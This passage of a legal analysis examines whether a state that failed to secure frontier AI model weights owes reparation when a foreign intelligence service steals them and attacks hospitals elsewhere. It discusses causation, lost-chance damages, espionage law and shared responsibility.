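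Arangio-Ruiz had argued for a different rule in 1989. He thought that where a breach was a decisive but not exclusive cause, making the state pay in full would be neither fair nor a proper use of causation. He proposed partial damages in proportion to the share of the injury presumably attributable to the breach. The state would still pay in full if the breach was the only cause, or if each event in a series was the exclusive cause of the next. A's breach could never meet either condition, because poor regulation doesn't compel a foreign government to attack a hospital.

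The difference could be large. If C's losses came to $100 million and a court attributed a fifth of them to A, A would owe $20 million under Arangio-Ruiz's proposal and the full $100 million under the commentary. The one-fifth share is hypothetical. Arangio-Ruiz admitted that no rigid criteria could determine the actual percentages, and he left them to the discretion of arbitrators and the skill of negotiators. This is a practical weakness but not a reason to reject the proposal, since national courts routinely make rough divisions of blame.

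His main illustration also differs from C's case. Portuguese courts had wrongly held an English wine exporter, Yuille, Shortridge and Co., liable after an irregular procedure. The firm claimed for the fall in its sales as well as its legal costs. The arbitrators found that part of the fall came from a crisis in wine production between 1839 and 1842 and from some poorly handled shipments, which would have hurt the firm even without the court proceedings. B's attack with the stolen model, by contrast, depended on a theft that A should have tried to prevent.

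Salvioli himself seems to have drawn this distinction. He supported dividing compensation where several causes were *independent*, but insisted that the causal link survived where the breach had favoured the later event. If one accepts that distinction, much of the authority for partial damages concerns a different problem from C's. A can still make a strong appeal to fairness, since many people would find it harsh to make a state robbed by B pay for all the damage that B then did.

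Whichever approach a court followed, C's carelessness could reduce the award. In the *Costa Rica Packet* arbitration of 1897, Dutch authorities had wrongly detained the captain of a British whaling ship, who missed the best of the season. The arbitrator awarded less than Britain wanted, partly because the ship's mate should have been able to take command and continue whaling. If C's hospitals had left a software patch uninstalled for a year and kept no backups, A could make a similar argument. Article 39 of the Articles on State Responsibility covers negligence by the person or body for whom a state is claiming, so it would not matter whether the hospitals were public or private.

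### How much *Corfu Channel* proves

The Commission relies heavily on *Corfu Channel* for its rule against reduction. The Court ordered Albania to pay everything Britain claimed, although it never found that Albania had laid the mines. This outcome fits the rule, but supports it less strongly than it appears to.

Because Albania stayed away from the hearing on compensation, nobody argued there that the minelayer should bear part of the loss. The Court therefore cannot really have rejected that argument. Paparinskis criticises the case on valuation rather than causation. He writes that it gives "virtually no guidance" on how a court should work out compensation, and quotes the Court as saying that it could satisfy itself "by such methods as it considers suitable".

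The order of events was also different, because the deliberate wrong, the minelaying, was already complete when Albania failed to warn the ships, and the mines needed no further human decision to explode. The case therefore offers little guidance on whether a state remains responsible when a third party makes a fresh decision after the breach. *Tehran Hostages* is somewhat closer, because the militants acted while Iran was failing to stop them, but the parties settled in 1981, before the Court fixed the amount of reparation.

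The *Alabama* award helps C more on this point. Confederate captains burned merchant ships on their own initiative, sometimes many months after British officials had failed in their duty, and Britain still had to pay. But the Treaty of Washington expressly allowed the arbitrators to award a lump sum if they found that Britain had failed in its duties, so A can answer that the arbitrators did not need a general theory of causation.

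### Rebels, armies and a shared loss in Congo

The International Court of Justice returned to these questions in *Armed Activities (Judgment)* (2022), this time with both sides arguing in detail. The Court had found in 2005 that Uganda unlawfully used force in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and occupied the district of Ituri. It now had to decide what Uganda owed, including for crimes that other armed groups committed.

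Congo argued that Uganda should pay for any damage that would not have occurred without its wrongful conduct, whatever the intervening causes. Uganda wanted proof that its breach was the direct and certain cause of each injury. The Court followed its earlier judgments in requiring a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the injury, but held that the necessary link may vary with the rule broken and the nature and extent of the injury.

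The ruling on Ituri shows how much that flexibility can matter. Uganda, as the occupying power, had failed in its duty of vigilance, which included preventing abuses by rebel groups "acting on their own account". The International Court of Justice held that Uganda owed reparation for all the damage resulting from the conflict there, even damage done by third parties, unless it could prove that its failure had not caused a particular injury. The rebels' crimes did not break the chain of causation, although they were as free and deliberate as B's acts.

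Outside Ituri, Uganda had not breached any duty of vigilance over rebel groups, so it owed nothing for harm done by groups that it neither controlled nor unlawfully supported. Where it had unlawfully supported a group, the Court would examine each category of damage to see whether that support was a sufficiently direct and certain cause. The result differed from Ituri because it depended on which duty Uganda had broken, much as the result in *Stansbie* depended on the decorator's duty.

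C would like to compare A to Uganda in Ituri, but the comparison fits the theft much better than the attack. A governs its own territory at least as firmly as any occupier, and C likewise accuses it of a lack of vigilance. However, the International Court of Justice tied its reasoning closely to occupation. Uganda had cited the *Bosnian Genocide* judgment, in which the Court had required more certainty that the state could have prevented the harm, and the judges refused to apply it because this was "a situation of occupation". The people Uganda failed to protect were also inside the district it controlled, whereas B stole the weights in territory A controls but used them outside it.

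The Court also considered injuries caused by more than one actor. In the Congolese city of Kisangani, Ugandan and Rwandan troops had fought each other. For some other damage, Congo had asked Uganda to pay 45 per cent, a figure meant to match the share of the country under Ugandan influence. The judges found no basis for that figure in law or in fact, but they also held that concurrent causes were "not sufficient to exempt" Uganda from any obligation to pay.

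The International Court of Justice went on to say that in some situations one actor may have to make full reparation for damage that two or more actors caused, and it cited *Corfu Channel*. In other situations, a court should divide responsibility among them. The Court's general discussion gives no test for telling these situations apart. The judges referred to the paragraph of the Commission's commentary on separable injuries, so the most likely reading is that a court should divide responsibility when the injuries can be separated. When two armies shell a city, each does some damage that the other did not. The closure of C's hospitals is a single injury that required both A's neglect and B's attack, which makes it more like the sinking of a ship than the ruin of Kisangani. A would argue that "other situations" also allows for Arangio-Ruiz's kind of fairness, and the passage does not clearly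 rule that out.

### Direct or foreseeable?

The Court's formula gives A an argument, because an injury that depends on two decisions by a foreign government is hard to call "direct". In *Causation in the Law of State Responsibility* (*British Yearbook of International Law*), Vladyslav Lanovoy argues that tribunals should instead ask whether the injury was foreseeable. He thinks this standard better serves the functions of the law of state responsibility, although the International Court of Justice has adopted directness, and so has the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea.

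Replacing directness with foreseeability would help C. Directness focuses attention on what happened between the breach and the injury, while foreseeability depends on what A could have expected at the time. A had plenty of warning that foreign services wanted frontier models and might use them for hacking. Foreseeability would also give governments a clearer reason to act on such warnings, because a state that ignored one would find it harder to argue later that the damage was too remote.

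A would argue that it could expect B to use a stolen model against somebody, but could not have known that the target would be hospitals, or that they would be in C. Ordinary negligence law usually requires only that the general kind of harm be foreseeable, and an international court would probably not require A to have predicted the specific victim. But this standard exposes A to claims from nearly every country for as long as the copy works. Foreseeability alone is too broad a test for a stolen general-purpose model, because almost any misuse of it is foreseeable. The purpose of A's duty must also limit the harms for which A is responsible.

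A Cambridge doctoral thesis with the same title as Lanovoy's article is more sceptical of the whole debate. It concludes that there is no substantial basis for treating directness, proximity or foreseeability as *the* test under general principles of law, and recommends collecting the solutions that courts have repeatedly used for recurring problems. *Causation in the law of state responsibility and the problem of overdetermination* (2015), by Ilias Plakokefalos, also finds the concept of causation in international law unclear. It focuses especially on cases where each of several causes would have been enough by itself, as when two fires meet and either would have destroyed the house. A's neglect and B's attack are not such a case, at least on the simple version of the facts, because A's neglect would have closed no hospitals without B's attack.

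The International Law Commission may eventually clarify some of this. It added compensation to its programme of work in May 2025, with Paparinskis as Special Rapporteur, and debated his first report (A/CN.4/793) in July 2026. Paparinskis asked members whether the Commission should describe the causal link more concretely. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation*, welcomed the idea but doubted that choosing one label would achieve much. He cited the Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission, which found that the competing terms "often provide limited assistance" and that in many cases the choice between them made no difference to the result. He would prefer the Commission to explain how the factors relate to each other, when each one governs and how much proof it needs.

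Oyarzábal also disagreed with Paparinskis that causation can be discussed separately from the duty a state has broken. He cited the Court's 2025 climate opinion, in which the judges repeated that the "sufficiently direct and certain" standard may vary with the rule in question. If his view prevails, C could argue that a duty to guard against other people's wrongs calls for a causal test that takes those wrongs into account. His list of subjects for later work includes the concurrence of causes, so the dispute over partial damages may come back. In June 2026 the International Law Commission's guide to the project still listed it as work in progress, and C's lawyers had to proceed without knowing the outcome.

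### From the break-in to the hospitals

Under current authorities, B's theft should not break the chain of causation. A court that reached this question would already have decided that A had to take reasonable care against foreign spies, so it would be strange to excuse A's failure to do so because a foreign spy committed the theft. The Ituri findings also support this conclusion, even allowing for their connection with occupation.

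B's attack on the hospitals is harder to decide, and C's answer depends on the purpose of the duty. If A had to protect the weights because other countries could suffer from their misuse, an attack of the kind that A had reason to expect from that model should not break the chain. The developer's own tests would again matter. If the model had broken into simulated hospital networks before its release, B's attack would look like an obvious next step. The chain would more likely be broken if B had used the model to design a new poison even though every test had shown it to be very poor at chemistry.

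The claim weakens as B does more with the copy. B might train it for two more years, connect it to its own hacking tools and attack C with a system in which the stolen weights were only one component. A's responsibility would not end on any particular day, but a judge would find it increasingly difficult to trace the harm clearly to A's neglect. B might also give a copy to an ally that then attacked C, which would add a second government's free choice. A court following the *Portuguese Colonies* award would ask whether A could have foreseen this, and states do share weapons with their allies.

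Some losses would fall outside the claim even if everyone had foreseen them. If B's software companies used the stolen model to win customers from C's companies, C might lose more money than it did from the hospital closures. But the duty is meant to protect other countries from dangerous misuse, not to protect their market share, and the Geneva arbitrators refused to consider comparable commercial losses in the *Alabama* dispute.

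Under the present rules, A would probably owe the hospitals full reparation for any loss that could not be divided by cause. A should still argue for a smaller share. In the main precedent against reduction, the defendant did not appear and so never asked for one, and the Court's remarks in 2022 leave later judges free to decide that a robbed state is in one of the "other situations".

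## Would better security have prevented the harm?

Even if B's free choice doesn't break the chain of causation, C still has to show that A's neglect made a difference. B's intelligence service may be so capable that it would have stolen the weights from a well-protected company too. In that case, A's neglect, however serious, had no effect on C's hospitals. Lawyers use a counterfactual test to determine whether the injury would have happened if the state had done its duty.

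The test follows from the purpose of reparation. In *Chorzów Factory* (1928), the Permanent Court of International Justice said that reparation should re-establish the situation that would "in all probability" have existed without the illegal act. If the hospitals would have closed anyway, C is already in that situation.

### A broken duty and no compensation

In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed about 7,000 Bosniak men and boys from Srebrenica. The International Court of Justice ruled on Serbia's responsibility in *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), usually called *Bosnian Genocide*. It held by 13 votes to 2 that Serbia had not committed genocide and by 11 to 4 that it had not been complicit, but by 12 to 3 that it had broken its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent the genocide. Serbia had closer political, military and financial links with the killers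 than any other party to the convention, and its leaders did nothing even though they could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk.

In paragraph 430 of the judgment, the Court explained why a state can't defend itself as Serbia did, by claiming that it was powerless. The duty is one of conduct, and a state breaches it by manifestly failing to take measures that were within its power and *might* have helped. Proof that every reasonable measure would have failed is "irrelevant" to the breach. The Court added that such proof is generally difficult, and that several states acting together might have succeeded where one could not. A therefore can't avoid a finding of breach by showing that no reasonable measure would have stopped B.

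Some lawyers would separate breach from causation less sharply. In 1978, the International Law Commission wrote that a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only if the event would not have happened without its conduct. The Cambridge thesis *Causation in the Law of State Responsibility* likewise argues that responsibility itself, and not only compensation, still requires a causal link. The Court's approach seems better for a duty to try, because a government could otherwise neglect that duty without being held responsible whenever the attacker was strong enough to succeed anyway.

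When the Court turned to compensation in paragraph 462, it accepted the defence it had rejected in paragraph 430. It required "a sufficient degree of certainty" that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had done its duty. Serbia had significant means of influence, but nobody had shown that they would have been enough, so the Court refused, by 13 votes to 2, to order compensation.

This is the most serious obstacle to C's claim for money, although the precedent has weaknesses. Bosnia had itself suggested a declaration as the remedy for the failure to prevent, so the judges heard little argument for compensation on that ground. They also said they were not laying down a rule for every duty to prevent. Because A and its company hold the network logs, C would want the Court to reverse the burden of proof, as it later did against Uganda. But the Court tied that ruling to Uganda's occupation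 of Ituri, so C should expect to carry the burden.

The Court also considered only whether Serbia could have averted the whole genocide, not whether prompt pressure might have saved some of the victims, although the killing lasted several days. C should avoid putting its case in such absolute terms. Better monitoring might have revealed the copying within a day, even if B still got in. If A had then warned other governments, the hospitals might have been offline for three days instead of three weeks. C could claim for the extra 18 days without proving that anyone could have stopped the theft.

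### One theft in six

Some invented numbers show how hard the test can be to pass. Suppose B had a 60% chance of stealing the weights with the company's actual security, and would have had a 50% chance with the security that A should have required. In 100 such attempts, B would succeed 60 times against the actual security and 50 times against the better security. A's failure therefore accounts for 10 of the 60 thefts:

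(60 − 50) ÷ 60 = 1/6, or about 17%

The calculation assumes that B could beat the weaker security whenever it could beat the better security. The answer is one sixth rather than 10% because C sues only after a theft, so the calculation excludes the 40 failed attempts.

C loses under an all-or-nothing test of what was more likely than not, because the better security would probably not have stopped this theft. To win, C would have to show that A's failure had more than doubled the chance of theft. Under a lost-chance approach, C would recover a sixth of its loss. The table shows the results of both approaches for a loss of $100 million, again with invented figures.

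| Chance of theft with actual security | Chance with the security A owed | Share of thefts due to A's failure | All-or-nothing award | Lost-chance award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 1/6 | Nothing | $16.7 million |
| 60% | 20% | 2/3 | $100 million | $66.7 million |
| 60% | 3% | 19/20 | $100 million | $95 million |

The International Court of Justice has never put a percentage on "a sufficient degree of certainty". If that standard is stricter than "more likely than not", C might get nothing in the second row either.

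Under the all-or-nothing test, A is oddly less likely to owe compensation when its likely attacker is stronger. A leading intelligence service would often succeed even against good security, so A's neglect rarely doubles the service's chances. Criminals depend more on carelessness, so A's neglect is more likely to double theirs. A government that feared only the best foreign services could therefore neglect its duty with little prospect of owing compensation.

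Nobody can measure these percentages reliably for a single operation, and C would do better with evidence of how B got the weights out. If A had failed to require an alarm on large outgoing transfers, and the logs showed terabytes leaving the network over nine days, a court might well be certain that an alarm would have stopped most of the copying. If A had ignored a warning about an employee's login details, one phone call would have stopped that attempt, though B might have got in another way a month later.

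C has a harder case if A's failure was never passing a law. C would have to show what the law would have required and how much of it the company would have implemented before the theft. Although C could easily prove that having no rules at all was a breach, it would struggle to connect that breach to a particular theft.

### Compensation for a lost chance

Dutch courts have awarded compensation for a lost chance over the same massacre. Rijnhout's *Mothers of Srebrenica* (2021) explains how victims' relatives sued the Netherlands, whose soldiers were in the town as UN peacekeepers. On 13 July 1995, about 350 Bosniak men were still inside the Dutch compound. The soldiers wrongfully failed to warn them how dangerous leaving was or offer them the choice to stay.

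The relatives then faced hypothetical questions much like C's about whether the men would have stayed, whether the Bosnian Serb forces would have found them, and what those forces would have done. The District Court was sufficiently certain that the men would have survived if the Dutch soldiers had not cooperated in their deportation. The Court of Appeal was not, but it put their chance of survival at 30% and held the state liable for that share of the damages. In 2019, the Dutch Supreme Court reduced the figure to 10%.

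This approach treats the lost chance as the damage. In the leading Dutch case, a lawyer failed to lodge an appeal. His client did not have to prove that the appeal would have succeeded, because the lawyer's mistake had deprived him of the chance to find out. The chance must be real and not negligible, and a one-sixth chance would qualify if a 10% chance did. Lost-chance awards are for cases where the breach may have made no difference, whereas Arangio-Ruiz proposed partial damages to divide a loss between causes that had definitely contributed to it.

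Over many cases, lost-chance awards would make careless states pay about the right total. If B committed 60 thefts that each cost a victim $100 million, awards of one sixth would come to $1 billion, the loss from the 10 thefts that better security would have stopped. But every award would be wrong. In 50 cases the careless state would pay for harm it had not caused, and in the other 10 the victim would recover only a sixth of what it was owed. International courts will probably see very few such cases, so the errors would have little opportunity to balance out. The estimates are also unreliable. The Dutch judges reached both 30% and 10% for the same group of men.

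C would have trouble presenting the lost-chance approach as a general principle of law. According to Rijnhout, Denmark, France, Italy, Portugal and Spain accept claims for a lost chance, but other European countries do not. The International Court of Justice did not discuss the approach in its 2007 judgment. If the real figures were close to 60% and 50%, C would therefore probably receive nothing under the present law. The lost-chance approach is still better for a duty of this kind, because it gives A a financial reason to improve security even if the improvements would not stop every attack. A and C could also adopt it in a settlement.

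### Following the copy

C has to consider more than whether better security would have stopped the theft. In the basic example, B itself attacks C with the stolen model, and remoteness is unlikely to defeat C's claim if A's duty was meant to prevent such attacks. But B might have managed to close the hospitals without the model. If there was an even chance of that, which is another invented figure, A's failure would account for half of one sixth, or one twelfth, of the risk, and a lost-chance award would fall to about $8.3 million.

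The claim is weaker if B loses control of its copy, for example if one of B's officers sells it to an armed group that then attacks C. C could argue that such leaks are foreseeable, because people with access apparently leaked models from Meta and Mistral. It could add that the weights are dangerous whoever holds them, so A's duty should cover this attack too. A would reply that it had no say in how B guarded the copy or chose its officers. Under the Court's "sufficiently direct and certain" formula, C would probably lose. It would have a better chance under the foreseeability standard that Lanovoy proposes in *Causation in the Law of State Responsibility*, at least if the leak and the attack came soon after the theft. If B's officer had instead published the weights for anyone to download, C might not be able to prove where its attacker got them.

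B might also never use the stolen model in an attack, but its engineers could study the weights to improve B's own models and make its drones or intelligence analysis more effective. C, as a rival of B, might then spend billions more on defence. This could be C's largest loss, but C would almost certainly recover none of it because the loss would be too remote. B's military strength has many sources, and nobody could say how much of C's new spending was due to one theft. Every other rival of B could make the same claim. The arbitrators in the *Alabama* dispute refused to consider a similar claim for the cost of a longer war.

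### Would another model have done?

A can also argue that B did not need the stolen model, because free alternatives are not far behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match the earlier scores of the best proprietary models. By his count, the lag at the start of December 2026 was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon Ergo. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026.

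For an attack on hospitals, the gap between open and closed models in hacking ability matters more than the gap in general ability, and it is larger. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't train their models on questions they have never seen.

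If B stole a newly released model in January, by August it could probably have downloaded one about as good at hacking. (An unreleased model would give B a longer lead.) An attack in March may therefore have depended on the theft, but an attack the following January probably did not. C could partly test this by running the stolen model and the downloadable one against a replica of the hospitals' network. If only the stolen model got in, A's argument would be much weaker.

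A would say that the theft only brought the harm from the March attack forward by five months. If so, A might owe little more than the cost of suffering the same loss earlier. But a court shouldn't assume that B would have attacked in August. B may have acted because of a crisis that was over by then, and the hospitals might have repaired the flaw that B used. A patient who died in March might not have been in hospital in August. The same reasoning applies if B's own companies were close to building an equal model, though A would find that difficult to prove.

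The literature on overdetermined harm gives C a further reply. In *Causation in the law of state responsibility and the problem of overdetermination*, Plakokefalos defines overdetermination broadly, as several causes contributing to one harmful outcome. An open-weight model that B never used contributed nothing. A gunman who shoots a man about to drink poisoned tea has killed him, even though the man would have died that day anyway. C would say that B likewise used only the stolen weights, so the alternatives should at most reduce the compensation. This argument works better against B, which resembles the gunman, than against A, which is more like a bodyguard who looked away. It is natural to ask whether the bodyguard would have made a difference, and the Court asked much the same question about Serbia in 2007.

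The counterfactual test gives a plainly bad result if B steals two models, one from A and one from State D, and uses both on the hospitals when either would have been enough. A and D could each argue that the other's model would have closed the hospitals anyway, and both would escape responsibility. Under the *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues, 2020), a proposed set of rules that Plakokefalos helped to write, states share responsibility when their wrongful acts contribute to an indivisible injury, and the contributions may be "individual, concurrent or cumulative". That wording seems wide enough to cover two careless states whose models B used together.

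It doesn't cover the more likely case, in which state B steals only from a company in state A but could easily have stolen from one in state D. D's weak security contributed nothing to the attack, and A can argue that B would otherwise have stolen from D's company. A should not be able to make that argument about a second insecure company in its own territory, because the counterfactual test assumes that A did its duty, which would have included supervising both companies.

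### What C can get without proving causation

If C can't prove causation, it can still obtain a ruling that A broke its duty. In *Bosnian Genocide*, the International Court of Justice held that a declaration of this kind was "in itself appropriate satisfaction" for Serbia's failure to prevent the genocide. It also refused the symbolic sum that Bosnia had requested for Serbia's breach of the Court's earlier orders. A declaration against A would not pay for hospital repairs, but it would establish a duty that the United States and Britain have declined to recognise, and later victims could cite the ruling.

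A would also have to stop any breach that was still going on. In 2007, the Court distinguished Serbia's failure to prevent the genocide, which was over, from its continuing failure to hand over Ratko Mladić, the Bosnian Serb general whom a UN tribunal had indicted for genocide. By 14 votes to 1, the Court ordered Serbia to take effective steps immediately. A would say that its breach ended when B finished copying the weights, but that would be unconvincing if B still had access to the company's network and was copying each new version.

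Under Article 30 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state must also offer assurances and guarantees that it will not repeat its breach, if the circumstances require them. Bosnia asked for such guarantees, citing fears about movements in Serbia that called for genocide, but the Court found those grounds insufficient. C would have stronger evidence if A's companies were protecting newer, more capable models with the same weak security. A court would probably let A choose the measures, so C might do better to negotiate for specific ones, such as a deadline for reaching level 4 and a promise to warn other governments of any future theft.

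## Is the thief also responsible, and who pays?

B is the more natural defendant because it stole the weights and carried out the attack. C would sue both A and B if it could, and A would want B to cover any compensation A owed. Much depends on which of B's acts broke international law, and the theft may not have broken it.

### Spying on a company

Most countries punish foreign spies under their own criminal law, but international law has no general rule against peacetime espionage. *The Riddle of the Sands*, an article on the subject, finds no treaty or firm customary rule that explicitly addresses it, and argues that debating whether spying as such is lawful is unhelpful. A's lawyers would do better to ask whether the way B spied broke some other rule.

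It makes little difference that B stole from a business rather than a ministry. *Scenario 09*, an analysis by the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn (CCDCOE) of a hypothetical trade secret theft, says that on the prevailing view no customary rule forbids economic cyber espionage. Governments disagree on whether TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, protects trade secrets from a foreign state. It is also unclear whether an investment treaty would let the company sue the spying state.

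In a scenario from CCDCOE, the Tallinn centre, a military unit working from its own country hacks several foreign companies with help from an insider and a diplomat at the embassy. CCDCOE concludes that using the embassy to help the hackers breached the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations. The diplomat, and perhaps the insider, may also have violated the victim state's sovereignty by working on its territory. But CCDCOE finds no state responsibility for the unit's remote hacking. A would therefore have a better case if B had sent an officer to copy the weights inside the company's offices than if B's officers had hacked the company from home.

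### Did the break-in violate A's sovereignty?

A's best argument against a purely remote theft is that B violated A's sovereignty, which includes authority over the computers on its territory. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) shows how far governments disagree about this, and the main positions would give different answers in A's case.

| Position | Who holds it | Is copying the weights from abroad unlawful? |
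|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised access by a state violates sovereignty | African Union, France | Yes |
| Spying on companies may violate it | Austria | Possibly |
| The intrusion must do real harm or interfere with government functions | Canada, Japan and, in similar terms, Germany and the Netherlands | Probably not |
| Sovereignty is not yet a separate rule in cyberspace | Britain | Not on this ground |
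| No clear commitment either way | United States | Unclear |

The African Union adopted the strictest view for its 55 members in January 2024. In the text, reproduced in CCDCOE's *Common position of the African Union (2024)*, it rejects the idea that a state may enter another's networks if the harm stays below a certain threshold. It warns that such a threshold would favour the most powerful states, because technical capabilities are so unequal.

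Austria and Canada might judge the same theft differently because they treat the victim's repairs differently. According to CCDCOE's *National position of Austria (2024)*, Austria would find a violation if spying on a foreign ministry forced the ministry to shut down its whole computer system for repairs. A robbed AI company might well have to do the same. But Global Affairs Canada's *International Law applicable in cyberspace* says that an intrusion is probably not a violation if the victim only has to reboot or reinstall an operating system. Canada also says outright that cyber espionage does not breach territorial sovereignty. Austria's position is less precise, and Just Security could not tell whether Austria exempts any intrusion that leaves the network undamaged.

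Kurosaki, a professor of international law at Tohoku University, thinks AI puts the United States and Britain in an awkward position. Both kept their legal positions loose, partly so that their own agencies could enter foreign networks. They now have model weights to protect, and a test based on damage does not cover the theft of weights because the original model keeps working. If B has not breached international law, A cannot take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may use to make a wrongdoer stop and make amends. A could still impose lawful sanctions or expel diplomats.

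Kurosaki believes that customary law is moving towards the African Union's view and that AI may speed this up. States keep breaking into each other's networks, but he argues that China and Russia usually deny their intrusions rather than claim a right to make them, and that denying a breach leaves the rule intact. That is a good answer, but it doesn't cover Canada, which openly says that cyber espionage is lawful under international law, or Britain, which openly doubts that the rule exists. He is probably right about where these countries' interests now lie, but they have not yet changed their legal positions. If A is the United States or Britain, it would be suing B under a rule it has so far declined to accept.

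### The promises of 2015

Governments have made political promises about one kind of economic spying. When China's president, Xi Jinping, visited the United States in September 2015, President Barack Obama announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of intellectual property. The promise, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*, covers trade secrets and other confidential business information, but only if the thief intends to provide a competitive advantage.

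Leaders of the G20 group of large economies made a similar statement that November. Their text, which Lawfare printed, says that no country "should conduct or support" such theft to give companies or commercial sectors an advantage. Neither promise is a treaty, so A could not base a lawsuit on either.

The leaders' promise covers only theft for commercial advantage. B would break it by giving the stolen model to its own AI companies. If B's intelligence service kept the model for cyberattacks, the theft would fall outside the promise, although it would be far more dangerous to C. One copy can serve both purposes, and A would have trouble proving which one B intended.

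B could use the limit in its defence, by arguing that governments that promised to give up only commercial theft meant to continue other kinds. Obama's announcement gives this argument some support, because he denied only that the United States engaged in economic spying "for commercial gain". The promises also seem to have changed little in practice. *State-sponsored economic cyberespionage and the risk to nations' prosperity*, a briefing note for a later G20 summit, concluded that the threat was greater than ever.

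### A lawful theft and an unlawful attack

The "intervening wrongful act" that A blames for C's injury may therefore include only B's attack on the hospitals, not its theft. The attack is much easier to condemn. Global Affairs Canada sees no breach in cyber espionage, but its example of a clear violation is a cyber operation that puts patients at risk by blocking patient records or emergency services. Austria goes further and regards a cyber operation that injures or kills people as an unlawful use of force. Britain would probably start from the rule against coercive intervention, so C might have to show that B was trying to force it to do something.

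A could still have owed C a duty to prevent the theft even if international law allows such thefts. States often have to prevent things that are not themselves breaches of international law, such as fumes from a private smelter. The reason for guarding the weights is the harm a thief could do with them, which is just as serious if the copying was lawful. But the lawfulness of the theft does weaken C's reliance on the *Corfu Channel* rule about territory, because that rule concerns acts contrary to other states' rights.

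Whether B also had a duty to secure the weights would matter more if B never attacked anyone. Suppose B lost control of its copy and a criminal gang used it against C's hospitals. The attack would not be attributable to B, and B's theft might have been lawful, so C might think of suing only A. But if A had a duty to keep dangerous weights out of the wrong hands, it is hard to see why B did not have the same duty once it held them. C should also claim against B for breaching that duty. B knew exactly what it had stolen, and its own agency held the copy, whereas A could act only through a private company.

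### Two debtors and one loss

In the main example, A has neglected its duty and B has attacked the hospitals, and C can hold each responsible for what it did. Article 47 of the Articles on State Responsibility states this principle for several states that commit the *same* wrongful act, as when two governments run an operation together. The article does not strictly apply to A and B because they committed separate wrongs, but the International Law Commission reaches much the same result when separate wrongs cause the same damage. A court judges each state by its own conduct and obligations.

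C cannot recover more than its loss. If C loses $100 million and a court orders A and B each to pay in full, C may collect from whichever pays first. Once A has paid $70 million, C can collect only the remaining $30 million from B. Article 47 expressly sets this limit, which also follows from the general rule that a victim is owed full reparation and nothing more.

A would then want B to refund its $70 million. Article 47 leaves open any right to such a contribution but does not create one. The Commission points to the 1972 convention on damage caused by space objects, under which jointly liable states divide the cost according to their fault, or equally if their shares of fault can't be established. Under a similar rule, A should be entitled to recover nearly everything, because B chose to attack a hospital and A was only careless, but B might not pay.

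If C somehow made B pay, B might ask A for a contribution because A had made the weights so easy to steal. The Commission's commentary says there may be cases in which one responsible state should not have recourse against another. It doesn't name any, but B's claim against A would be a good example.

The *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility*, by Nollkaemper and colleagues, fit the example better than Article 47 does. They expressly cover separate wrongful acts that cause one indivisible injury, and require each state to make full reparation unless its contribution was negligible. A would surely invoke that exception, which might cover a regulator's failure to complete one routine form but would not cover the lack of an alarm that would have stopped most of the copying.

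Principle 12 is better for A because it gives a state that has made full reparation a right of recourse against the others. But if A settled with C for $40 million of a $100 million loss, it would not have made *full* reparation and might have no right to a contribution. The text of the principle also doesn't specify how large B's share should be.

Nollkaemper and colleagues say that their principles build on existing law but sometimes interpret it in new ways. They are scholars and practitioners, and governments have not adopted their text, so a judge would probably treat it as a helpful proposal. The International Court of Justice moved somewhat closer to their position in *Armed Activities*, where it accepted that one state may sometimes have to pay for all the damage that several caused.

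### Why poor security is not assistance

C might try to tie A more closely to the attack by arguing that A was B's accomplice. Under Article 16, a state is responsible if it aids or assists another state in committing a wrongful act. The assisting state must know the circumstances of the act, and the act must be one that would also be wrongful if that state committed it. The International Law Commission's commentary adds that the assisting state must have given its help with a view to facilitating the wrongful act.

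A meets almost none of this description. It gave B nothing, did not want B to have the weights, and did not know that B was planning to attack hospitals in C. According to the commentary, even a state that knowingly gives another state money or equipment does not normally bear the risk that the recipient will misuse it. In *Bosnian Genocide*, the Court similarly distinguished complicity in genocide, which requires a positive act of help, from failure to prevent it, which can consist of doing nothing.

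The *Guiding Principles* relax the first of these requirements. Under Principle 6, an assisting state meets this requirement if it "knew or should have known" the circumstances. C could argue that A should have known what a foreign service would do with a model that was good at hacking. But Principle 6 still requires the state to aid or assist "knowingly", and a government that has merely failed to regulate a company has not aided anyone.

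The case would be different if A were B's ally and C's enemy, and A's intelligence agency told the company to leave a server unprotected for a weekend so that B could collect the weights for its attack. In 1986, Libya accused Britain of similar help after Britain let American aircraft use its bases to bomb Libyan targets. Britain did not deny helping, but said the raid was lawful self-defence.

Even then, C might not recover everything from A. An assisting state owes reparation for the consequences of its own help, but it does not have to compensate for an attack that would clearly have happened without that help. To claim for assistance, C would therefore have to return to the question of whether B would have closed the hospitals some other way. That would make C's case harder to prove, with little prospect of more money.

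### A's own claim against B

A is also a victim and could bring its own claim for the theft. It would first have to show that the break-in was unlawful, perhaps because B's officers had worked on A's soil or because the court accepted the African Union's view of sovereignty. It would then have to estimate what the company lost in sales or in its lead over competitors, and perhaps add what the government spent on investigating. The company's loss is not the cost of training, because it still has its model.

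B would reply that the company's carelessness had practically invited the theft. Article 39, under which careless hospitals could reduce C's award, would also apply to the company. Its carelessness therefore counts against A's claim, even though it is not attributed to A when C sues. The carelessness need not be gross. In the *Delagoa Bay Railway* arbitration of 1900, over Portugal's takeover of a railway in Mozambique, the arbitrators thought that the circumstances that counted against the railway company justified reducing what Portugal had to pay.

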